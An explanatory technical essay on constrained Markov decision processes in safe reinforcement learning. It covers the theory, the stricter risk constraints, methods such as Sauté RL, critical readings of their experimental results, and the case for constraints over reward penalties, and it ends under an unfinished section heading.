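# Constrained Markov decision processes in safe reinforcement learning: the theory and the experimental evidence

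## Reinforcement learning, cost functions and the constrained criterion

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid doing damage. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) combines both requirements. In addition to the reward, the designer defines one or more cost functions, which measure the number or severity of unsafe events, and sets a limit on the expected total of each. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) call the CMDP the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*.

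*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an industrial robot arm that may damage itself or the plant, or hurt people nearby, while it learns to assemble a new product. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 for each finished product and incurs a cost of 1 each time it strikes something. The designer could then ask for as many products as possible while keeping the expected number of collisions per shift at two or fewer.

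### Markov decision processes

The mathematics starts from the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which has a reward but no costs. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, and a reward function. At each step the agent observes the state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It then receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. For the robot arm, the state might include the angle and speed of every joint and the position of the parts, and the action might be the torque at each motor.

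A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards the agent collects, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and one 1,000 steps away keeps almost none. Chance plays a part in the policy and in the environment, so the same policy earns different returns on different runs. The standard goal is therefore to maximise the expected return:

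$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right].$$

Almost every algorithm uses three related quantities. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onward if the agent follows $\pi$. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows $\pi$. Their difference, $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage. If the arm's expected return is 10 from its present position, and 12 if it first lowers its gripper, then lowering the gripper has an advantage of 2. Achiam and colleagues define the same three quantities for costs by replacing the reward with the cost function, so an action can have a positive advantage for reward, which is desirable, and a positive advantage for cost, which is not.

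### From tables to neural networks

A three-by-three grid with four possible moves has 36 state-action pairs, few enough for a computer to store a separate number for each, which is called the tabular setting. If the transition probabilities are also known, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, yields an optimal policy subject to the cost limits. This approach quickly becomes impractical as problems grow. An arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives $10^{14}$ states. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that has adjustable parameters, now usually a neural network, which takes a description of the state and returns action probabilities or values. Changing one parameter alters behaviour in many states at once, including states the agent has never visited, so theorems proved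 for the tabular setting need not hold for networks.

Most constrained methods for neural networks build on policy-gradient training. The agent acts with its current policy, records the results, and uses them to estimate the advantage of each action it took, usually with the help of a learned value function. It then computes the gradient, the direction of parameter change that makes actions with positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, takes a step in that direction, and collects new data with the updated policy. Choosing the step length is difficult because the estimates describe the old policy in the states it visits, and they no longer apply after a long step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that taking several plain gradient steps on one batch of data often produced destructively large policy changes.

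Two algorithms deal with this by holding the new policy close to the old one. The older is trust region policy optimization (TRPO), from 2015. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, first proved a bound:

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

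Here $L$ is an estimate of the new policy's return that uses the states the old policy visits, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage. An algorithm that maximises the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. But the proof assumes exact advantages, and the penalty is so large that it permits only tiny steps (at $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant $C$ is 39,600 times $\epsilon$). Schulman and colleagues therefore ran a different algorithm, which estimates advantages from samples, replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence (the trust region), and measures the divergence on average over states instead of at the worst state. The theorem no longer guarantees improvement for this algorithm, but it still tended to improve steadily in their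 experiments on simulated swimming, hopping and walking and on Atari games.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, is simpler. It looks at the ratio $\rho$ between the new and old probability of each recorded action and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage, $\epsilon$ is now a small setting such as 0.2, and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the ends of the interval. Once an action with positive advantage has become 20% likelier, making it likelier still earns nothing further. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, penalties on the divergence between 0.62 and 0.74, and no restraint at all −0.39, a figure that owes its sign to one task on which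 training ended worse than random. The support for PPO is this kind of experiment; the paper contains no counterpart to TRPO's theorem. Both algorithms remain in use as starting points. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the TRPO bound, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes PPO as its point of departure.

TRPO's limit and PPO's clipping restrict how far a policy moves in one update, but they don't restrict unsafe behavior. A robot arm's policy can stay inside the trust region at every update and still make the arm hit nearby objects. Preventing these collisions requires a separate limit on cost.

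### Seeds

Results with neural networks also depend on chance more than newcomers tend to expect. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator, and in these experiments it can determine the network's initial parameters, the agent's random choices and the chance events in the simulator. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents software for training agents in the robot simulator Gazebo, demonstrates the seed's effect on a hovering task. Five runs with the same seed gave identical policies and a final return of 18.43 each time. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7%. If a new method beat an old one by 5% on that task, with one run of each, the result would not show that the new method was better.

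In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the two averages was statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$), even though the algorithm was the same. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), all the deep reinforcement learning papers that Henderson's group had reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. The PPO comparison above used three per task. Giving two algorithms the same seed does not solve this problem. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that networks of different sizes draw different quantities of random numbers when they are initialized, so two agents sharing one global seed soon face different chance events.

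### Safety after training and safety during training

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning to maximise expected return in problems where it is important to respect safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". The "and/or" covers two different problems. If the arm trains in a simulator, its collisions harm nobody, and only the finished policy has to be safe. If it trains on the factory floor, every intermediate policy has to be safe too, including the early ones, which are trained on very little data. This stricter requirement is called safe exploration.

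An agent that explores at random has to reach a bad state before it can label the state as bad. In helicopter control, a popular test problem at the time, that state can be a crash from which the agent cannot recover. García and Fernández conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid such states completely without some outside knowledge, such as a teacher's demonstrations. The winner of the helicopter task in a 2009 reinforcement learning competition used this kind of knowledge, starting from networks that copied error-free teacher policies. However, the competition scored performance only after the learning phase.

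### Four ways to change the goal

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into those that change how the agent explores and those that change its goal. They sort the changes to the goal into four groups.

Under the worst-case criterion, the best policy is the one whose worst possible return is highest. In an example from Heger, two policies have expected returns of $311 + 2\gamma$ and $310 + 2\gamma$. Maximizing expected return favors the first, but in the worst case it earns only $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second still earns $310 + 2\gamma$. The worst-case criterion therefore selects the second, which seems sensible here. In general, though, the criterion gives full weight to disasters that may never happen. Gaskett tested a worst-case learning rule in a small world with a cliff and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

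A risk-sensitive criterion combines return and risk in one objective, with a parameter that sets how much the risk counts. Risk may mean the probability of ending in an error state, such as a crash, or the variance of the return. Using variance penalises returns above the mean as heavily as returns equally far below it.

The constrained criterion selects the policy with the highest expected return among those that keep other expected quantities within set limits. Under this criterion, the designer of the helicopter's controller would cap the expected number of crashes, whereas a designer using a risk-sensitive criterion would choose a weight for crashes.

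Most of the remaining criteria come from finance. Value-at-risk, for example, is a threshold that losses exceed only with some small probability. One method in this group estimates the whole distribution of returns, but according to the survey it had proved effective only on a problem with 14 states.

Their constrained group is broader than the CMDP of later work. It includes methods that set a minimum expected return, methods that cap the variance of the return, and methods that let the agent visit only states from which it can get back to the start with a chosen probability. They also list three drawbacks. First, the designer has to pick the threshold and can easily make it too loose or too tight. Second, the limits do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Third, a threshold on the return or its variance is a poor measure of danger in most risky settings. A separate cost function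 addresses the third drawback, since it can count collisions directly, but does little about the other two.

### From operations research to deep reinforcement learning

Constrained Markov decision processes (MDPs) are much older than safe reinforcement learning and come from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run systems such as queues, inventories and networks. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the use of linear programming for MDPs to 1960. He regards a chapter on "state-action frequencies and problems with constraints" in Cyrus Derman's 1970 book as the starting point for MDPs with additional constraints.

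The standard reference is Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes the central problem as designing a controller that minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on others. The quantities are typically delays, losses and throughput, which were practical concerns in telecommunications. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that networks had begun to carry voice, video and data together, and each kind of traffic needed its own bounds on delay and loss. A limit on an average works well there because one late packet of data harms nobody, but it is less obviously suited to a robot working beside a person.

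Learning algorithms followed slowly. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) cites a 2005 actor-critic method by Vivek Borkar, which learns a policy and a value function side by side. Uchibe and Doya proposed a policy-gradient method in 2007, but Achiam and colleagues object that it could not prevent a policy from becoming unsafe. In 2010, Abe and colleagues reported an early deployment of a constrained learning system, used for tax collection at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance under legal, business and resource constraints.

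Researchers began applying neural networks to CMDPs on a larger scale in 2017, when Achiam and colleagues adapted the trust-region approach to these problems and tested the result on simulated walking robots. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers CMDPs, multiplier methods and the 2017 algorithm in its safety chapter, then turns to alternatives such as shields, which block unsafe actions from outside the policy. Researchers now compare these methods on shared benchmarks such as Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks.

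The field thus inherited exact results from operations research, most of them for problems small enough to write down in full, and combined them with algorithms whose support is largely experimental. TRPO shows how easily a proof and a test in the same paper can concern two different procedures. This difference matters more with safety limits, because a guarantee is a large part of what a constrained method offers. What have researchers proved about constrained Markov decision processes, what have they tested, and do the proofs and tests concern the same algorithms?

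## What a constrained Markov decision process requires, and what it does not promise

In symbols, a constrained Markov decision process adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ and limits $d_1, \dots, d_m$ to an ordinary MDP. The expected cost of a policy is its expected discounted total:

$$J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_i(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, c_i(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 c_i(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

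With $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. Each limit applies to an expectation, which averages over the starting state of an episode (one run of the task), the environment's random responses, and the policy's own random choices. Most of what a CMDP does not guarantee follows from this averaging.

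Discounting applies to costs as well, so a collision late in a long episode adds almost nothing to the total, which makes discounted cost hard to defend as a measure of safety. Practitioners therefore often limit an episode's total undiscounted cost while still training on discounted values. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) explicitly limits undiscounted cost and uses discounted cost only in the network that predicts future cost during training.

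### The occupancy measure and the linear program

The linear program that solves small, known CMDPs describes a policy by where the agent spends its time instead of by its action probabilities. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. The shares add up to 1. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post that works through the classical theory, derives the identity that makes this useful:

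$$(1-\gamma)\,J_r(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

and likewise for every cost. Return is a complicated function of the action probabilities, because a change in one state alters how often the agent reaches all the others. In terms of $x$ it is a weighted sum.

Not every set of shares is possible, since an agent cannot spend time in a state that it never reaches. The time spent in a state must equal the time from episodes that start there plus the time from arrivals. With $\rho(s)$ for the probability of starting in $s$, and $u$ for the state from which the agent arrives, the full problem becomes

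$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x \ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,d_i \quad \text{for each } i,\\
& \sum_b x(s,b) = \gamma\sum_{u,b} x(u,b)\,P(s|u,b) + (1-\gamma)\,\rho(s) \quad \text{for each } s.
\end{aligned}$$

The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software finds the optimum. The policy is then $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_b x(s,b)$. The three-by-three grid needs 36 variables, nine balance equations and one inequality for each cost. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ in front of the limit is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues print the program without it, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ this omission would permit 100 times the intended cost.

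The same argument shows that the agent needs no memory. Any policy, even one that depends on the whole history of the episode, has an occupancy measure that a policy depending only on the current state can reproduce. The two policies then have the same expected return and the same expected costs.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The short route pays 10 and has an expected cost of 0.5, because it crosses a busy corridor. The long route pays 4 and costs nothing. The limit is 0.2. There is only one decision, so the occupancy measure is just the probability of each route. If the robot takes the short route with probability $p$, its expected cost is $0.5p$ and its expected return is $10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p$. The limit allows $p$ to be at most 0.4. The best policy therefore takes the short route 40% of the time and earns 6.4. (At a penalty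 of 12 per unit of cost the two routes would be worth exactly the same, a fact that matters for Lagrangian methods.)

A deterministic policy always takes the same route. Always taking the short route breaks the limit, so the best feasible deterministic policy takes the long one and earns 4. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but adding even one cost limit removes that guarantee. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with $M$ constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one. With one limit, the agent therefore needs to randomize in at most one state.

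Some designers will not accept a policy that makes even one random choice. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that randomly changes lanes. But ruling out randomness lowers the return and makes the computation much harder. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

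Deciding whether any feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard even with only two constraints. The blog post proves this with a map of $N$ places. The agent earns 1 each time it leaves home, and the two constraints force its return to equal that of an agent who comes home exactly every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can meet them only if its route visits every place once before returning, and deciding whether a map has such a route is a well-known NP-hard problem. McMahan gives an algorithm that finds, in polynomial time, a feasible deterministic policy with nearly the best return. The algorithm expands the state to include the return the agent still has to earn, then minimises cost.

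The optimal policy also depends on where episodes start, which again is not true of ordinary MDPs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives another example, in which an agent that starts on the left can stay put or make a profitable move that counts −1 towards a safety score, while an agent that starts on the right automatically scores +1. The average score must be at least zero. If every episode starts on the left, the agent may never make the move. If three quarters do, it may make the move a third of the time, and if half do, it may always make it. The move is equally dangerous in each case, but because the constraint applies to the average, harmless episodes on the right offset harmful ones on the left.

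### What a limit on the average leaves open

The expected cost of 0.5 on the short route could come from different corridors. In one, the robot has a 0.5 chance of a cost of 1, say a bumped trolley. In the other, it has a 0.005 chance of a cost of 100, say an injured person. The CMDP treats the two alike, so in both the best policy takes the short route 40% of the time. That means a bumped trolley on one trip in five, or an injury on one trip in 500. A designer who considers the injuries worse has to raise the cost assigned to them, since the framework has no other way to express that judgement.

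If costs are never negative, a limit on expected cost restricts bad episodes a little. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a total cost of $k$ or more is at most $d/k$, here $0.2/100$, or one trip in 500. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses a related bound, that the average cost over the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes is at most the expected cost divided by $\varepsilon$. For the worst 1% of trips this gives $0.2/0.01 = 20$, a hundred times the limit. The injury corridor reaches both bounds exactly, so a limit on the average alone cannot guarantee tighter ones.

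Once the policy's coin has come up "short", the trip has an expected cost of 0.5, two and a half times the limit of 0.2. If the robot solved the problem again at the entrance to the corridor, with the same limit, it would have to turn back. This conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that limits on expected frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle.

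*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) proves that the principle holds if the limit can change along the way: an optimal policy remains optimal at each state it reaches, for a problem with a modified constraint there. In the robot's case, the modified limits would be 0.5 on the short route and 0 on the long one, which average to 0.2. This fully answers the mathematical question, but it is less reassuring for a person standing in the corridor, where the limit is 0.5 rather than 0.2.

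Nor does the definition, which concerns a single policy, put any limit on collisions during learning.

### Stricter kinds of constraint

Researchers have several ways to restrict individual episodes. Let $C$ be the total cost of one episode.

A chance constraint requires $P(C > d) \le \delta$, so the total cost $C$ may exceed the limit $d$ with probability at most $\delta$. A joint chance constraint limits the probability of entering any unsafe state during the episode.

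Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\delta$ of episodes, and a CVaR constraint keeps that average below $d$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\} \le d.$$

(Papers disagree on notation. Some write $\alpha$ for the bad fraction and others for the remainder, so "CVaR at 0.01" can mean nearly opposite things.)

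An almost-sure constraint requires $C \le d$ with probability 1. McMahan distinguishes it from an anytime constraint, under which the running total must stay within the budget at every moment. The two coincide when costs are never negative, but differ for something like fuel, where a car could run out halfway and still end its journey with enough in the tank.

A per-state constraint, also called an instantaneous constraint, applies to each step separately: $c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t$ for every $t$. Kushwaha and colleagues list motor torque, a drone's altitude and drug dose as examples, since exceeding such a limit once can do irreversible damage. This differs from a limit on the total, because an arm can respect its torque limit at every step and still wear out, and an episode can include a violent jerk and still stay within its total budget.

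The table shows how much the choice matters for the two corridors. It gives the largest share of trips on which the robot may take the short route when $d = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Constraint | Cost of 1, probability 0.5 | Cost of 100, probability 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 40% | 40% |
| Chance | 10% | 100% |
| CVaR | 2% | 2% |
| Almost sure | 0% | 0% |

The chance constraint lets the robot use the injury corridor on every trip, because the 0.5% injury rate is below the permitted 5%. It restricts how often the cost exceeds the limit, but not by how much. CVaR accounts for severity, though this only shows at a higher limit. With $d = 1$, a CVaR constraint permits the trolley corridor on every trip and the injury corridor on 10% of trips, while an expected-cost constraint permits either corridor on every trip.

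The stricter almost-sure constraint lowers the robot's return to 4, from 6.4 under the expected-cost constraint. It also rules out any stretch of road with some chance of an accident, which may leave no feasible policy in an environment where risk is harder to avoid.

### Which forms convert into which

In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) compare seven forms of constraint and ask when an algorithm built for one can handle another. They call one problem transformable into another if some choice of cost function and limits in the second gives exactly the same feasible policies. The second problem is a conservative approximation if all its feasible policies satisfy the first problem's constraints but it excludes some policies that the first allows.

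Their results cover two families of constraints, those on expectations and those that must hold with probability 1. In the first family, the most general form limits the expected cost at each time step, with a limit that may vary over time. They argue that it covers the standard CMDP constraint and limits on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. In the second family, the most general form also applies at each step with a varying limit, and it covers both almost-sure limits on the total cost and per-state constraints with a fixed limit. They give no conversion between the families. Their seven forms do not include CVaR, and they mention limits on variance only as work outside their scheme.

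A constraint from the first family can approximate a chance constraint. The probability of entering an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. This approximation can be much stricter than the chance constraint. For example, a robot that spends 20 steps in an unsafe area in 1% of its episodes, and none in the rest, has a probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 0.2. If each episode ends at the first unsafe step, the count can only be 0 or 1, so the two quantities are equal and an ordinary CMDP without discounting expresses the chance constraint exactly.

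The survey's conversion of the standard CMDP constraint into limits on each step needs more care. Wachi and colleagues set the limit at each step to the expected budget remaining at that step, which depends on the policy under evaluation, so a designer cannot set it in advance. Suppose an episode has two steps and a total limit of 0.2. A policy that uses the whole budget on the first step is feasible, and so is one that uses it all on the second. Fixed limits that allow both policies must be at least 0.2 on each step, but such limits also allow a policy that uses 0.2 on both steps, for a total of 0.4. The survey's definition requires identical feasible sets, so the conversion fails unless the limits can change with the policy.

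The probability-1 version has the same feature, because the remaining budget depends on what has happened in the episode. In this version, however, telling the agent how much budget is left is a simple remedy.

### Sauté RL: putting the remaining budget into the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a method on this remedy (the name is short for "safety augmented"). Let $z_t$ be the budget left at step $t$. It starts at the limit and shrinks with every cost:

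$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_c},$$

where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs, equal to 1 for Sauté in all their experiments. The agent observes $z_t$ along with the ordinary state, so it can drive boldly with 18 units left and carefully with two. An ordinary CMDP policy has no access to this number. The method also changes the reward. While the budget lasts the agent receives its normal reward, and once $z_t$ falls below zero it receives a large fixed penalty $n$ at every step instead.

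The result is an ordinary MDP with one extra state variable for each constraint. Sootla and colleagues implemented it as a wrapper around the simulator, so any standard algorithm can train on it. Because the limit sets the extra variable's starting value, they could train one policy on limits drawn at random between 5 and 100 and choose the limit after training.

They prove that if the penalty is infinite, and some policy avoids it, the optimal policy of the new MDP is also optimal under the almost-sure constraint. No program can train with an infinite penalty, so they also prove that the optimal values for a finite penalty $n$ approach those of the infinite case as $n$ grows, under mild continuity assumptions. In their experiments on balancing a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with outlying costs, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000, probably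 for numerical reasons.

Sootla and colleagues also used the double pendulum to compare Sauté with constrained policy optimization (CPO), the 2017 method of Achiam and colleagues, and with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, which learns a weight for the cost during training. The networks trained with these two baselines kept the average cost within the limit by favouring safety from some starting positions and performance from others. Low costs from the first group offset high costs from the second, so the costs of single episodes varied widely.

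The paper also reports the mean cost for two more tasks, along with the cost levels that 90% and 99% of episodes do not exceed. In Reacher, a simulated arm must stay out of a region, with a cost budget of 10. In Point Goal, a small robot drives to a target near a hazard, with a budget of 20. All constrained versions build on TRPO. PID-Lagrangian adjusts the cost weight with a feedback controller, and CVaR-Lagrangian constrains the worst 1% of episodes.

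| Method | Reacher: mean / 90% / 99% | Point Goal: mean / 90% / 99% |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, no constraint | 18.15 / 19.14 / 19.36 | 16.18 / 52.00 / 55.08 |
| Sauté | 4.51 / 8.78 / 9.12 | 0.19 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| CPO | 9.95 / 11.69 / 13.18 | 17.92 / 52.00 / 58.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 6.44 / 12.44 / 14.85 | 19.21 / 52.00 / 55.05 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 5.68 / 10.02 / 10.94 | 18.24 / 52.00 / 59.78 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | 7.81 / 13.90 / 17.41 | 0.93 / 0.00 / 33.02 |

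On Reacher, every constrained method has a mean cost below 10, but only Sauté keeps 99% of episodes below 10. On Point Goal, the gap between the mean and the highest-cost episodes is far larger. CPO and both expected-cost Lagrangian methods meet the limit of 20 on average, but incur a cost of 52 or more in at least a tenth of episodes. Sauté's return on Point Goal is 2.77, against 2.96 for TRPO-Lagrangian, a difference well within the reported standard deviations of about 0.5.

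The Point Goal comparison is nevertheless weaker evidence against Lagrangian methods than it looks. TRPO without any constraint already averaged 16.18, below the limit, so an algorithm that constrains the mean had nothing to correct. The results show clearly how the two problem definitions differ, but they are little evidence of how well each algorithm solves its own problem. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté for this task but ran the baselines on default settings, and they took the figures in the table from training data, not from separate test episodes. They note that none of the Lagrangian methods had converged on Reacher.

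Sauté was not safe with probability 1 either. Its mean cost was 0.19 and its 99th percentile was zero, so at most one episode in a hundred had any cost, and those episodes averaged about 19 or more. The paper reports a few outliers that broke the limit. On a simpler pendulum task, no test episode broke it across five seeds with 100 episodes each. But even if those were 500 independent trials of one policy, they would be compatible with a violation rate of up to about 0.6%. The method does not address violations during training, and the experiments do not cover several constraints at once.

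### Utility and risk constraints in 2026

Sauté has since become a standard baseline, and its central device reappears in newer work. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, also give the agent a running total of its costs. They keep the Lagrangian approach but constrain a function of the total cost instead of the total itself. In their experiments the function is the excess over a budget $b$:

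$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - b,\ 0)\big] \le 0.$$

Episodes that cost less than $b$ no longer offset episodes that cost more. Requiring the average excess over $b$ to be exactly zero is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint, because a quantity that is never negative can average zero only if it is zero with probability one. The algorithm allows a small tolerance, partly because no policy can bring the average excess below zero. The agent estimates the excess with a network that predicts the whole distribution of future returns and costs, not just their means.

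The most informative experiment changed one component at a time on CarGoal1, a driving task from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. The budget was 25, with five training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each. "Varied budgets" means that a single policy was trained on many budgets, as in Sauté.

| Version | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
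| Excess cost, varied budgets (full method) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Expected cost, varied budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Excess cost, fixed budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Expected cost, fixed budget | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |

The version with an expected-cost constraint and varied budgets solves the CMDP almost perfectly, with a mean cost of 24.4 under a limit of 25. However, its cost exceeds 25 in more than a third of episodes, by an average of 21 in those episodes. The full method cuts the expected excess from about 7.6 to 0.6 and reduces the return by only 2%. With a fixed budget, the same change of constraint almost eliminates violations but reduces the return by 18%. Controlling the cost of single episodes can therefore lower the return slightly or substantially, depending on how the agent trains. Even the full method is far from satisfying the constraint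 as written, since it exceeds the budget in nearly one episode in ten.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires report that on Safety Gymnasium, their method matched or beat all baselines on six velocity tasks and beat them on all sixteen navigation tasks, judged by the benchmark's own test of mean cost below 25. On the velocity tasks, they chose the best of four budgets after training, an advantage most baselines lacked. A version with a separate limit for each type of cost addresses a gap in Sauté. On a harder driving task, it earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45, while the version with a single combined limit earned 12.5 at a cost of 17.2. The authors give no optimality guarantee for the algorithm and name the lack of theory as the main limitation.

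Rare events are also hard to measure, which affects every method that constrains the tail. If one episode in 1,000 exceeds the limit, nine out of ten batches of 100 episodes contain no violation, and an estimate that counts violations comes out as zero. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that estimates based on counting or on CVaR break down when the permitted violation rate is low. Its method extends CPO and instead uses Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the total cost:

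$$P(C \ge d) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (d-\mu)^2} \quad \text{for } \mu < d.$$

All episodes, including harmless ones, contribute to the mean and standard deviation, so the estimate stays stable. The bound is loose because it holds for any distribution. With a mean cost of 15, a standard deviation of 5 and a limit of 25, it puts the probability of exceeding the limit at no more than 20%, whereas the true probability for a bell-shaped distribution is about 2%. To keep the bound below 5% with the same standard deviation, an agent would have to lower its mean cost to about 3.

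## The argument for constraints instead of penalties in the reward

A designer can discourage unsafe behaviour without a CMDP by subtracting a weighted cost from the reward. The agent receives $r - w\,c$ at every step, where $w$ is a fixed penalty weight, and any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the result. This method needs no cost limits and no new theory, so anyone who recommends constraints has to show what is wrong with using a penalty.

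*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced Safety Gym, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration. It did not favour any particular algorithm.

### The case Ray, Achiam and Amodei made

They argue first that designers should specify safety separately from the task. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use to a robot that has to assemble doodads, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. They conjecture that this separation also makes safety requirements easier to learn, though they ran no experiment to test this.

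Ray and colleagues add that safety already has the form of a constraint. They cite engineering standards for the view that engineers make a system safe by keeping it away from hazards, the circumstances that lead to harm. This supports constraints in general better than it supports the CMDP, because "stay away from the hazard" sounds like an almost-sure constraint, whereas a limit on expected cost lets the agent encounter the hazard occasionally.

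The main objection to penalties is that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight will produce the desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fines. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

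A fixed penalty weight also places no requirement on the policies the agent follows during training, even if the optimal policy under that weight is safe. The definition of a CMDP places none either, and Ray and colleagues concede that the framework by itself does not describe how to attain safe exploration. Safety during training is therefore a reason to prefer algorithms that respect the limit while learning, if any exist, rather than the CMDP framework itself.

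Finally, they say that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A threshold expresses this directly, whereas a weighted sum keeps rewarding every reduction at the same rate, so the agent may sacrifice useful work for unnecessary safety. Their own scoring rules fit this argument badly. If two agents both satisfy the limit and earn the same return, the rules favor the one with the lower cost rate over training. They justify counting costs below the limit by saying that equal sums of cost typically carry equal risk. If that is right, the limit marks a level of risk that the designer has decided to accept rather than a point of saturation.

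### Two routes and one weight

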